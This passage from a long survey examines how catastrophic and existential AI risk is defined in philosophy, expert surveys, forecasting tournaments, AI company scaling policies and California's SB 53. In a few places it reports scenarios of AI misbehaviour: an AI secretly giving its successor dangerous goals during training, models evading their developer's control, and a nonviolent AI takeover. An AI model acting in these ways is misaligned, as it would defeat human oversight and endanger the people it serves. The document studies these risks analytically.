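4. The weakened system reaches a threshold where even a modest shock can bring it down.

Interactions between risks are essential. Even a thousand recessions in unconnected countries would remain separate recessions, but a financial crash becomes much harder to contain if disinformation has destroyed trust in governments.

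Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

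On the 2013 grid, one stolen identity would be a personal, endurable harm, job losses in one region would be a local, endurable harm, and the final collapse would be existential if it were permanent. The grid has a cell for each event but no way to show how they are connected. Kasirzadeh can therefore keep the existing definition of existential risk while challenging the habit of judging how dangerous a cause is by the harm it does on its own.

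The scenario is less convincing as an example of a modest trigger, because a simultaneous attack on three continents would be a major catastrophe even in a healthy society. The last step is also doubtful. Like Liu and colleagues, Kasirzadeh responds to the example of past collapses by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected. She cites Covid-19, but the world recovered from most of that disruption, so interconnection alone does not make the damage permanent.

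She also answers the objection that such a process is too complicated to predict. She argues that the complexity is a reason to monitor how harms combine, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She would leave the most advanced AI under centralised oversight, like nuclear weapons. But she does not estimate where the critical thresholds lie, so regulators could not yet tell how close society was to one.

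### Responses in 2025 and 2026

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, places Kasirzadeh's idea alongside Bostrom's 2002 "whimper" scenario in which evolution slowly erodes what people value. In the paper's own scenario, AI gradually replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. This loss might become irreversible without a sudden collapse, so it could be even harder to notice than the disaster Kasirzadeh describes.

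*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual loss of control as a causal chain in which capable AI spreads, displaces workers and leaves people unable to afford what they need to survive. Preventing the first step is difficult because people want capable AI. The paper therefore places most of the protection later in the chain, in how society adopts AI and whether society meets people's basic needs. A severity rating for the final outcome would not help to choose where in the chain to intervene.

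*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses the claim that ordinary human recklessness and bad decisions are more urgent than a future AI takeover. On that view, if existing problems gradually worsen, they are more likely to cause serious harm than existential harm. Kasirzadeh would accept the concern about existing problems, but not the assumption that they will stay below the existential level.

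Jedlička (2026) makes the most direct criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out the people who would organise against it. Workers might strike, voters might demand restrictions, and governments might change course, which could slow or reverse the trend before society reached any threshold.

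Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, and her diagram allows for temporary recoveries, but resistance never changes the overall direction. Jedlička is right that this needs an argument. His own account still includes a danger, because he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term for much smaller harms that develop through repeated conversations between a person and an AI system. Each reply to a distressed user might be sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, yet the conversations together could leave the user worse off. The paper argues that such harms deserve attention alongside existential risks, whether or not they could bring down a civilisation.

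## Extinction as a category in AI research, surveys and public argument

In 2002, Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence as one of eleven ways intelligent life might suddenly die out. By 2023, researchers were asking thousands of AI specialists how likely such an outcome was, and the heads of AI companies had signed a public warning about it. Some of the people involved worked with Bostrom or reused his definitions, so the connection with his grids is easy to document, but in other cases there is only a resemblance.

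### From the 2008 book to the 2023 statement

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book that contains the 2008 grid, also has a chapter on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky warned against imagining that a machine would have human motives. It could kill people without hating them, because it could use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

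Bostrom, who co-edited that book, made the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage, in which he describes human beings as useful resources, "such as conveniently located atoms", and concludes that the outcome could easily be humanity's rapid extinction. *Superintelligence* also repeats his 2013 definition of existential risk almost word for word. Bostrom devised the grids himself, so he brought their top corner, existential risk, directly into the best-known book on AI risk.

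In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticises two later warnings, the scenario "AI 2027" and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that both depend on reasoning from Bostrom's 2014 book and a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, in which AI improves itself very fast, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have lethal goals. Good's paper appeared 37 years before the first grid, so his part of the reasoning did not come from it. The grids also classify outcomes rather than the causes this reasoning describes.

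*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a technical research agenda, cites Yudkowsky's 2008 work only within a passage quoted from an article by Jason Matheny, so the citation may be weaker evidence than it looks. The passage says that people are poorly equipped to recognise or plan for extinction, and it seems to refer to Yudkowsky's chapter on cognitive biases in the 2008 book, not his chapter on AI. The agenda also allows that AI might cause human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence, so it doesn't depend on Bostrom's idea of superintelligence.

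The most famous document on extinction risk from AI is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published in May 2023. Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed it. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement cites no sources. The phrase "global priority" also appears in the title of Bostrom's 2013 paper, but it is too common to prove a link.

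The statement is narrower than Bostrom's category, because it leaves out permanent tyranny and every other existential catastrophe that people survive. It also places extinction among "societal-scale risks", most of which would fall outside the existential cell, so someone could sign it without believing that extinction belongs in a separate category. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) later used the wording as a survey item. About 40% of the students surveyed agreed with it, and those who had taken a class in AI were more likely to agree.

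### How the definition got into survey questions

Bostrom also helped bring the category into surveys. In 2012 and 2013, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent four groups of experts a questionnaire, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They asked how good or bad the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence" would be for humanity, and the worst of the five options was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

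The research organisation AI Impacts later asked almost the same question, using the same term for the technology, but changed the words in brackets to "e.g. human extinction". Respondents no longer needed to know Bostrom's vocabulary, though they had to decide for themselves what else was as bad as extinction.

The 2023 edition is the one that people usually quote. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. According to AI Impacts, invitations went to 18,459 working email addresses, which gives a response rate of 15%. As well as the general question, each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the period:

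| Possible cause | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Future AI advances** | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| **Human inability to control future advanced AI systems** | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| **Future AI advances within the next 100 years** | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The survey's phrase has the same two parts as Bostrom's definition of existential risk, extinction and a comparably bad permanent loss. "Permanent and severe" corresponds to his "permanently and drastically". But the survey's phrase concerns people losing power, while Bostrom's definition concerns humanity losing its potential. If machines made every important decision forever and people led long, happy lives under them, a respondent could reasonably call that severe disempowerment. Bostrom would count it as an existential catastrophe only if a much better future had been possible.

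Combining extinction and disempowerment in one question also hides how many deaths respondents expected. Someone who answered 5% might have meant a 1% chance of extinction and a 4% chance of disempowerment, or the reverse. Headlines in January 2024 mostly left out this distinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* summarises them as reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

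The second row of the table is odd. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than disaster from AI advances in general, yet its median is twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so the answers are inconsistent across the group but not for any individual. The same two medians appeared in 2022. Perhaps people find an outcome more believable once they read how it could happen.

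Grace and colleagues acknowledge such effects and cite a much more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates fell when the question included example odds of other rare events. The survey is therefore much better evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously than that its probability is about 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome on the scale of extinction at 10% or more. Yet 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

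Several researchers objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. The general question does require this assumption, but the three in the table don't state it. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions about extinction didn't specify a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, pointed out that the six venues did not include AI ethics conferences.

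AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers some of this. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. A small group of worried people is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. None of this addresses van Erven's complaint about the wording. Naming a mechanism in the question might not satisfy him either, because the one question that did so produced the highest answers.

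### Asking the question differently

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of 4,260 researchers. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

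O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to surveys like the one by AI Impacts, whose questions they think hide the diversity of researchers' views. The two results are compatible, though, because the AI Impacts figure is a probability that respondents estimated, while this one is a share of respondents. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction can still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The team also coded "alignment and control" as a separate worry, named by another 4%, and some of those respondents may have had the same disasters in mind.

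Only a small minority of the people invited to each survey took part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share of invitees who started their survey. The final sample of 4,260 is about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited, and AI Impacts uses this lower rate when it compares the two surveys.

More recent surveys show that results depend heavily on who answers and which options they are given. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at Harvard to a version of the AI Impacts question. The average answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend an event on existential risk are not a typical sample, and the organisers had also added the condition that AI development continue "unimpeded".

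*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks by severity and likelihood, and separately to pick the three areas that concerned them most up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first as a concern, with 27%. Unsafe use and overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. Severity alone did not determine which risks the experts thought most deserved attention, just as a risk's position on the grids does not determine its priority.

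Surveys have also moved from probabilities to policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new poll in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Someone could hold that position because of worries about jobs or surveillance, without expecting extinction.

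### Separating catastrophe from extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, avoided the combined question. Its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament used two definitions:

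- **Catastrophe:** over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.
- **Extinction:** fewer than 5,000 people remain alive.

The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of extinction from AI at 0.38%. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Both groups therefore thought an AI catastrophe would probably leave survivors. A question about extinction alone would have left out most of the risk they saw.

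In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the work, describes these as two types of existential catastrophe. On Bostrom's grids, a disaster that killed 15% of humanity would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. The 10% figure matches Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' 2016 definition of a global catastrophe, but that definition has no five-year limit.

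Both definitions depend only on how many people die or survive, which makes them easy to check. A permanent dictatorship run with AI would therefore be neither a catastrophe nor extinction if it kept nearly everyone alive, but the AI Impacts question would include it. This is one reason not to treat the 3% from the tournament and the 5% from AI Impacts as measurements of the same thing.

In May and June 2026 the institute repeated the catastrophe question with a new panel and two assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians, here beside those of 2022:

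| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superforecasters, 2022** | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| **AI experts, 2022** | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| **Experts, 2026, if progress is slow** | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid** | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts were apparently slightly less worried about this century in 2026 than in 2022, but this may not reflect a real change, because the panels were different and the new figures are conditional on a scenario. The bottom row is most relevant to anyone who thinks rapid progress is now likely. In that scenario, the median expert attributed two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI.

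The 2026 panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62%, while the members of the public on the panel put it at 35%. Fifty deaths is far below Bostrom and Ćirković's markers for a global catastrophe, but $100 billion falls in the range they left vague.

Widening the category can also reduce disagreement. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute had sceptics and worried forecasters debate AI risk at length. They ended about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe, about the same gap as at the start. But when the question covered the next thousand years and included major falls in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The longer period must explain some of that agreement, so it is hard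 to tell how much came from the broader definition.

### One word for several outcomes

People who work on AI often call their estimate of the probability of disaster "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Writers who collect these estimates still tend to list them side by side.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes the 2023 statement on extinction and two probability estimates. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, gives a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a 10–25% chance that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Both may have had extinction in mind, but their words would also fit a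 collapse from which humanity recovered, and such a collapse would be outside the existential cell.

News coverage in September 2026 also mixed extinction with other outcomes. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported an estimate that is plainly about extinction. In the same week, Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Such a loss might kill everyone, or it might leave people alive with no say in the future. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered a poll from the following week, in which respondents could have taken "destroy humanity" to mean any of these outcomes.

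### The objection from AI ethics

Many researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and working conditions in AI think that ranking risks this way does harm. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, is among the most prominent. In March 2023, she and three co-authors responded to an open letter that had called for a pause in AI development. They argued that the letter's hypothetical dangers came from longtermism and distracted from actual dangers. The actual dangers they named were the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

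Gebru later wrote a paper with Émile Torres that connects the race for artificial general intelligence with transhumanism, longtermism and, further back, eugenics. Torres had tried to repair Bostrom's grid in 2015 and afterwards became one of his best-known critics. In essays from 2021, Torres quotes the remark that even the worst disasters of the past were "mere ripples", and argues that people who think this way will find it easy to overlook present suffering. If the Second World War is a ripple, the wrongful arrest of one man because of a face-recognition error hardly matters. On Bostrom's grids it would be a personal, endurable harm, in the same cell as a stolen car.

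The journal *Nature* made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial, which told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes the complaint from outside the rich countries, accusing wealthy parties in the global North of trying to minimise future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It mentions the misinformation campaigns that Kenya experienced before chatbots existed. It questions why existential risk should come first, but does not dismiss that risk.

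The usual reply is that ranking harms by size does not deny the smaller ones. All three grids place genocide below extinction, and nobody concludes that genocide is acceptable. Bostrom stressed that endurable risks can be terrible. *Big bang, low bar* answers *Nature* with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. By that standard, a small chance of extinction deserves some attention even if every present harm is real and certain.

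This is a good answer to the charge of denial, but Gebru and others mostly object to where attention and money go. A ranking can be accurate and still lead people to neglect whatever is at the bottom. The ripples remark also goes further than a ranking needs to, and the critics are right that it belittles the victims. But someone can reject the remark and keep the grid, because the cells don't depend on it.

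Whether talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms is partly a question of fact. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* divides the distraction argument into steps and finds gaps in each. Critics say, for example, that fear of extinction inflates hype and investment. They would have to show that the fear caused the investment and that the investment then drew effort away from present harms. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the fear and the investment. AI companies also have commercial reasons to care about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

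Some writers doubt that the two sets of problems are separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's harms may make other existential risks worse, an idea close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey also did not seem to treat the two as competing concerns. Of those asked, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of worsening inequality.

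### Testing the distraction hypothesis

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea on the public in three online experiments in 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports on 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3.

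Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three of them read five news headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, respectively. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. The control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes by whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. (Study 1 asked only about the capability of AI, a measure that Hoes and Gilardi later decided mixed up likelihood and impact.)

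If existential risk distracts people, those who read about it should have become less concerned about immediate harms. These are the effects of the existential headlines:

| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI could cause existential harm (1–5)** | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| **AI could cause immediate harm (1–5)** | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
| **Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10)** | +0.36, not significant (Study 2) | +0.07, not significant |
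| **Impact of immediate harm (1–10)** | −0.42, borderline (Study 2) | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so the table uses results they corrected for this. Only the −0.42 result supports the critics' worry about distraction. Its corrected P value was 0.051, just above the conventional 0.05 limit, and the effect disappeared in the larger third study. The evidence as a whole is against distraction, though the worry was reasonable after Study 2.

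Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They also gave the two about the same score for impact, which is surprising because they were asked to suppose that the outcome had occurred. Perhaps a ten-point scale is too narrow to show the difference between mass job losses and human extinction, or perhaps people who don't believe in a disaster find it hard to rate how bad it would be. These readers did not come away with the ranking that critics fear, in which existential risks are placed above immediate harms.

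The experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines. They did not examine the decisions of editors, foundations or legislators, where Gebru and others expect most of the damage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that the result is evidence against distraction in individual readers but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' agendas. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes claimed only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

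Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (Kohout 2026) reports that the danger to civilisation dominated the headlines for weeks in September 2026, ten months after their paper came out. A few weeks of headlines are not lasting pressure, so Trippenbach and colleagues may still be right. Those weeks also offer a better test of the critics' claim than any online experiment could. Researchers could check whether grants, news coverage and bills on discrimination or working conditions declined afterwards.

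## Severity thresholds in AI company policies, laws and incident scales

A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model, or a state that fines companies for concealing dangers, has to decide which harms count as catastrophic, whereas someone answering a survey can leave the word vague. AI companies began publishing such definitions in 2023, and California wrote one into law in 2025. Most of them specify a number of people or a sum of money, as Bostrom and Ćirković did in 2008, but use far smaller numbers.

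### What each definition counts

Three definitions of severe harm appeared in 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, gave tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of extreme harm. Anthropic (2023) set a lower number of deaths in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains voluntary commitments on handling increasingly capable models. OpenAI included the third definition in the trial version of a similar policy, published in December.

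Both companies later changed their definitions, OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties.

California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a July 2025 draft.

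| Text | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shevlane and colleagues, 2023** | Extreme risk | Tens of thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| **Anthropic, September 2023** | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| **OpenAI, December 2023** | Catastrophic risk | Death of or severe harm to many people | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
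| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| **SB 53, July 2025 draft** | Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| **SB 53, as enacted in September 2025** | Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| **OpenAI's legal framework, 2026** | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion |
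| **Anthropic, July 2026** | Catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure |

Where a row gives two thresholds, either one is enough.

Anthropic's 2023 definition covered only harm that an AI model caused directly and that would not have happened without the model. Anthropic called broader social processes important but left them out, so the policy would not have covered Kasirzadeh's slow collapse, in which many small failures add up. Anthropic added in a footnote that the worst catastrophes could be much larger than the figures given, so the definition put extinction in the same category as the deaths of a few thousand people.

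OpenAI's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk included existential risk, just as the 2008 grid treats existential risks as the worst subset of global catastrophic risks. OpenAI's 2025 definition uses the term "severe harm" instead and does not mention existential risk. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Its July 2026 policy reserves the term for the worst harms that advanced AI might cause and gives two examples, existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The second example resembles Baum and Handoh's definition of a global catastrophe, which also specifies no death toll.

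An outsider can check whether an accident killed more than 50 people much more easily than whether it fundamentally destabilised a global system. The loss of precision matters less than it might seem because Anthropic's staff apply the policy before a model has harmed anyone, so even with a numerical threshold they would be estimating the death toll of an event that might never happen.

The policy's one benchmark is for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic has in mind events with consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19. Sundaram and Mani's lower figure for Covid-19 was 7 million deaths. That is close to Bostrom and Ćirković's marker of 10 million, and it is 140,000 times the number in California's law. The benchmark is loose because the policy does not specify which consequences to compare, and the pandemic also caused economic damage and years of disrupted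 schooling.

Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic is concerned about AI systems that could carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, an AI that helps to train its successor might secretly give it dangerous goals, which would hurt nobody at the time but would make the future more dangerous. Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe similarly counts a loss of expected value when the loss happens, even if the worst consequences come later. Anthropic's wording requires only the higher odds to be irreversible, so it includes cases where humanity could recover from the catastrophe itself.

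### Two definitions in one company

OpenAI and Anthropic each use one definition of catastrophic risk for their own policy and another for the law. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and acknowledges that its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. The *Preparedness Framework*'s "thousands" of people is at least 20 times the 50 in the governance framework, and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars is at least 100 times the governance framework's $1 billion.

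OpenAI's framework also differs slightly from SB 53. It mentions more than 50 fatalities, while the law also counts serious injuries, so an explosion that badly injured 60 people and killed none would meet the law's figure but not OpenAI's. The difference probably has little practical effect, because OpenAI offers its figure as an example and says elsewhere that the framework covers catastrophic risks as the law defines them.

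Anthropic says its separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, less than two weeks before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. In its June 2026 proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) recommended a legal definition in line with SB 53. In its own July policy, however, Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition and uses the term in its "plain meaning".

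These positions are compatible, since a company can support a broad legal duty while prioritizing a narrower set of dangers. But a statement that a model poses little catastrophic risk could mean two very different things, depending on the document.

Here is how four imaginary events would fare. In the first three, an AI model gives the attackers expert-level help:

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 |
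|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A chemical attack kills 60 people** | Catastrophic | Below the threshold | Probably not catastrophic | Not a global catastrophe |
| **An engineered virus kills 5,000 and does little economic damage** | Catastrophic | Severe harm | Probably not catastrophic | Not a global catastrophe |
| **An engineered virus kills 12 million** | Catastrophic | Severe harm | Catastrophic | Global catastrophe |
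| **An AI takes over the world without violence and rules it badly forever** | Only if enough people or property also come to harm | Only if enough people or the economy also come to harm | Catastrophic | Global and existential catastrophe |

The takeover is among the worst outcomes on Bostrom's grids, yet it might cause fewer casualties than a plane crash. Definitions that count only casualties and money can therefore miss it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definitions of catastrophe and extinction miss it for much the same reason.

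European law partly fills this gap. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of deaths. One of the four risk categories in OpenAI's legal framework is harmful manipulation, which includes interference in elections and campaigns that undermine democracy. A model that helped a party win power permanently by deceiving voters could fall into this category even if nobody died. SB 53 has no equivalent category. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and has not yet divided the category into levels of risk.

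### The conditions in California's law

SB 53 applies to the developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A risk is catastrophic under the law if it is "foreseeable and material" and the model could materially contribute to enough harm in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
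- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these three kinds of conduct alongside the 50 casualties and $1 billion, as though any one of them were sufficient. In the enacted text, the conduct and the harm have to occur together. A model that escaped its developer's control and hurt nobody would meet the definition only if the escape created a material risk of harm on the required scale.

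The definition therefore sorts risks by cause as well as severity, unlike Bostrom's grids. If a model's bad medical advice killed 200 people over a year, the deaths would probably not count, because they would not come from one incident and bad advice is not on the list. The law also excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere and harm from lawful activity by the federal government.

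The number of people in the bill's definition fell from 100 to 50 during the summer of 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a draft that used 100 for a hearing on 16 July. The draft used 50 by the time the committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) came out on 11 September. That analysis lists many ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, but it does not mention this change, which on its own makes the definition broader.

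The rest of the definition had become narrower in the meantime:

| | July draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of people** | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| **What counts as one event** | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| **Cyberattacks** | The model conducts or assists in one | The model carries one out without meaningful human oversight |
| **Other crimes** | Limited human intervention | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |

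Suppose criminals used a model as an assistant to shut down a hospital network, and 150 patients died. The July draft would have covered the danger of such an attack. The enacted law might not, because the criminals were directing the model, although it would cover an attack that killed 60 people if the model carried it out alone. Comparing the two thresholds is therefore not enough to tell whether the enacted law covers more or fewer disasters than the draft.

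The second analysis also reports that a fall in share value does not count as a loss of property. This exclusion matters because bad news about an AI product could easily reduce a company's market value by billions of dollars in an afternoon. Bostrom and Ćirković's definition leaves unclear whether such losses count.

The probability a law requires can matter more than the number of casualties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill that became New York's RAISE Act had a narrower standard than California's SB 53 because it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A one-in-a-million chance that a model would cause human extinction would hardly meet that standard. It is unclear whether so small a chance would be "material" under SB 53, because the definition gives no percentage. Bostrom's 2002 test, by contrast, required only some subjective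 probability of disaster, so the largest harms could qualify however unlikely they were.

### The distance from the 2008 figures

Bostrom and Ćirković's marker of 10 million deaths for a global catastrophe is 200,000 times the enacted threshold of 50 people, and their marker of $10 trillion is 10,000 times the enacted threshold of $1 billion. They said that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not qualify as a global catastrophe, and even these figures are 200 times and 10 times the enacted thresholds.

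Setting the dollars against the people shows how the balance between the two thresholds has changed:

| Threshold | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clearly a global catastrophe, 2008** | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| **Clearly not one, 2008** | 10,000 | $10 billion | $1 million |
| **SB 53, July draft** | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| **SB 53, enacted** | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
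| **US military standard, 2012** | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |

The last column shows that financial damage now has to be much larger, relative to casualties, before it counts. If SB 53 as enacted had kept the 2008 ratio, 50 people would have corresponded to $50 million. The column is not an estimate of what a life is worth, because SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, and legislators doubled the ratio by halving the number of people and leaving the dollar amount unchanged.

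OpenAI's 2025 threshold is harder to place because thousands of deaths would fall below the lower marker in Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 definition, but hundreds of billions of dollars is well inside the range they left vague. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion might therefore be a global catastrophe under that definition, whereas a weapon that killed 3,000 people and did little other damage would not. Taking OpenAI's figures as 2,000 people and $200 billion gives a ratio of $100 million per person, five times that of SB 53.

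In absolute terms, California's figures are much closer to those in MIL-STD-882, the military safety standard, than to the 2008 marker. They are about 50 times the standard's single death and 100 times its $10 million. In both texts, either casualties or financial losses are enough to meet the threshold. These similarities do not show that legislators borrowed from the standard, since anyone defining a disaster would probably think of deaths and dollars.

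In 2023, Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. It thanked ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, for substantial advice. OpenAI credits Meta's safety framework with informing its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. It also names METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, along with standards from the International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as influences on its legal framework.

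### Why a legal threshold can be low

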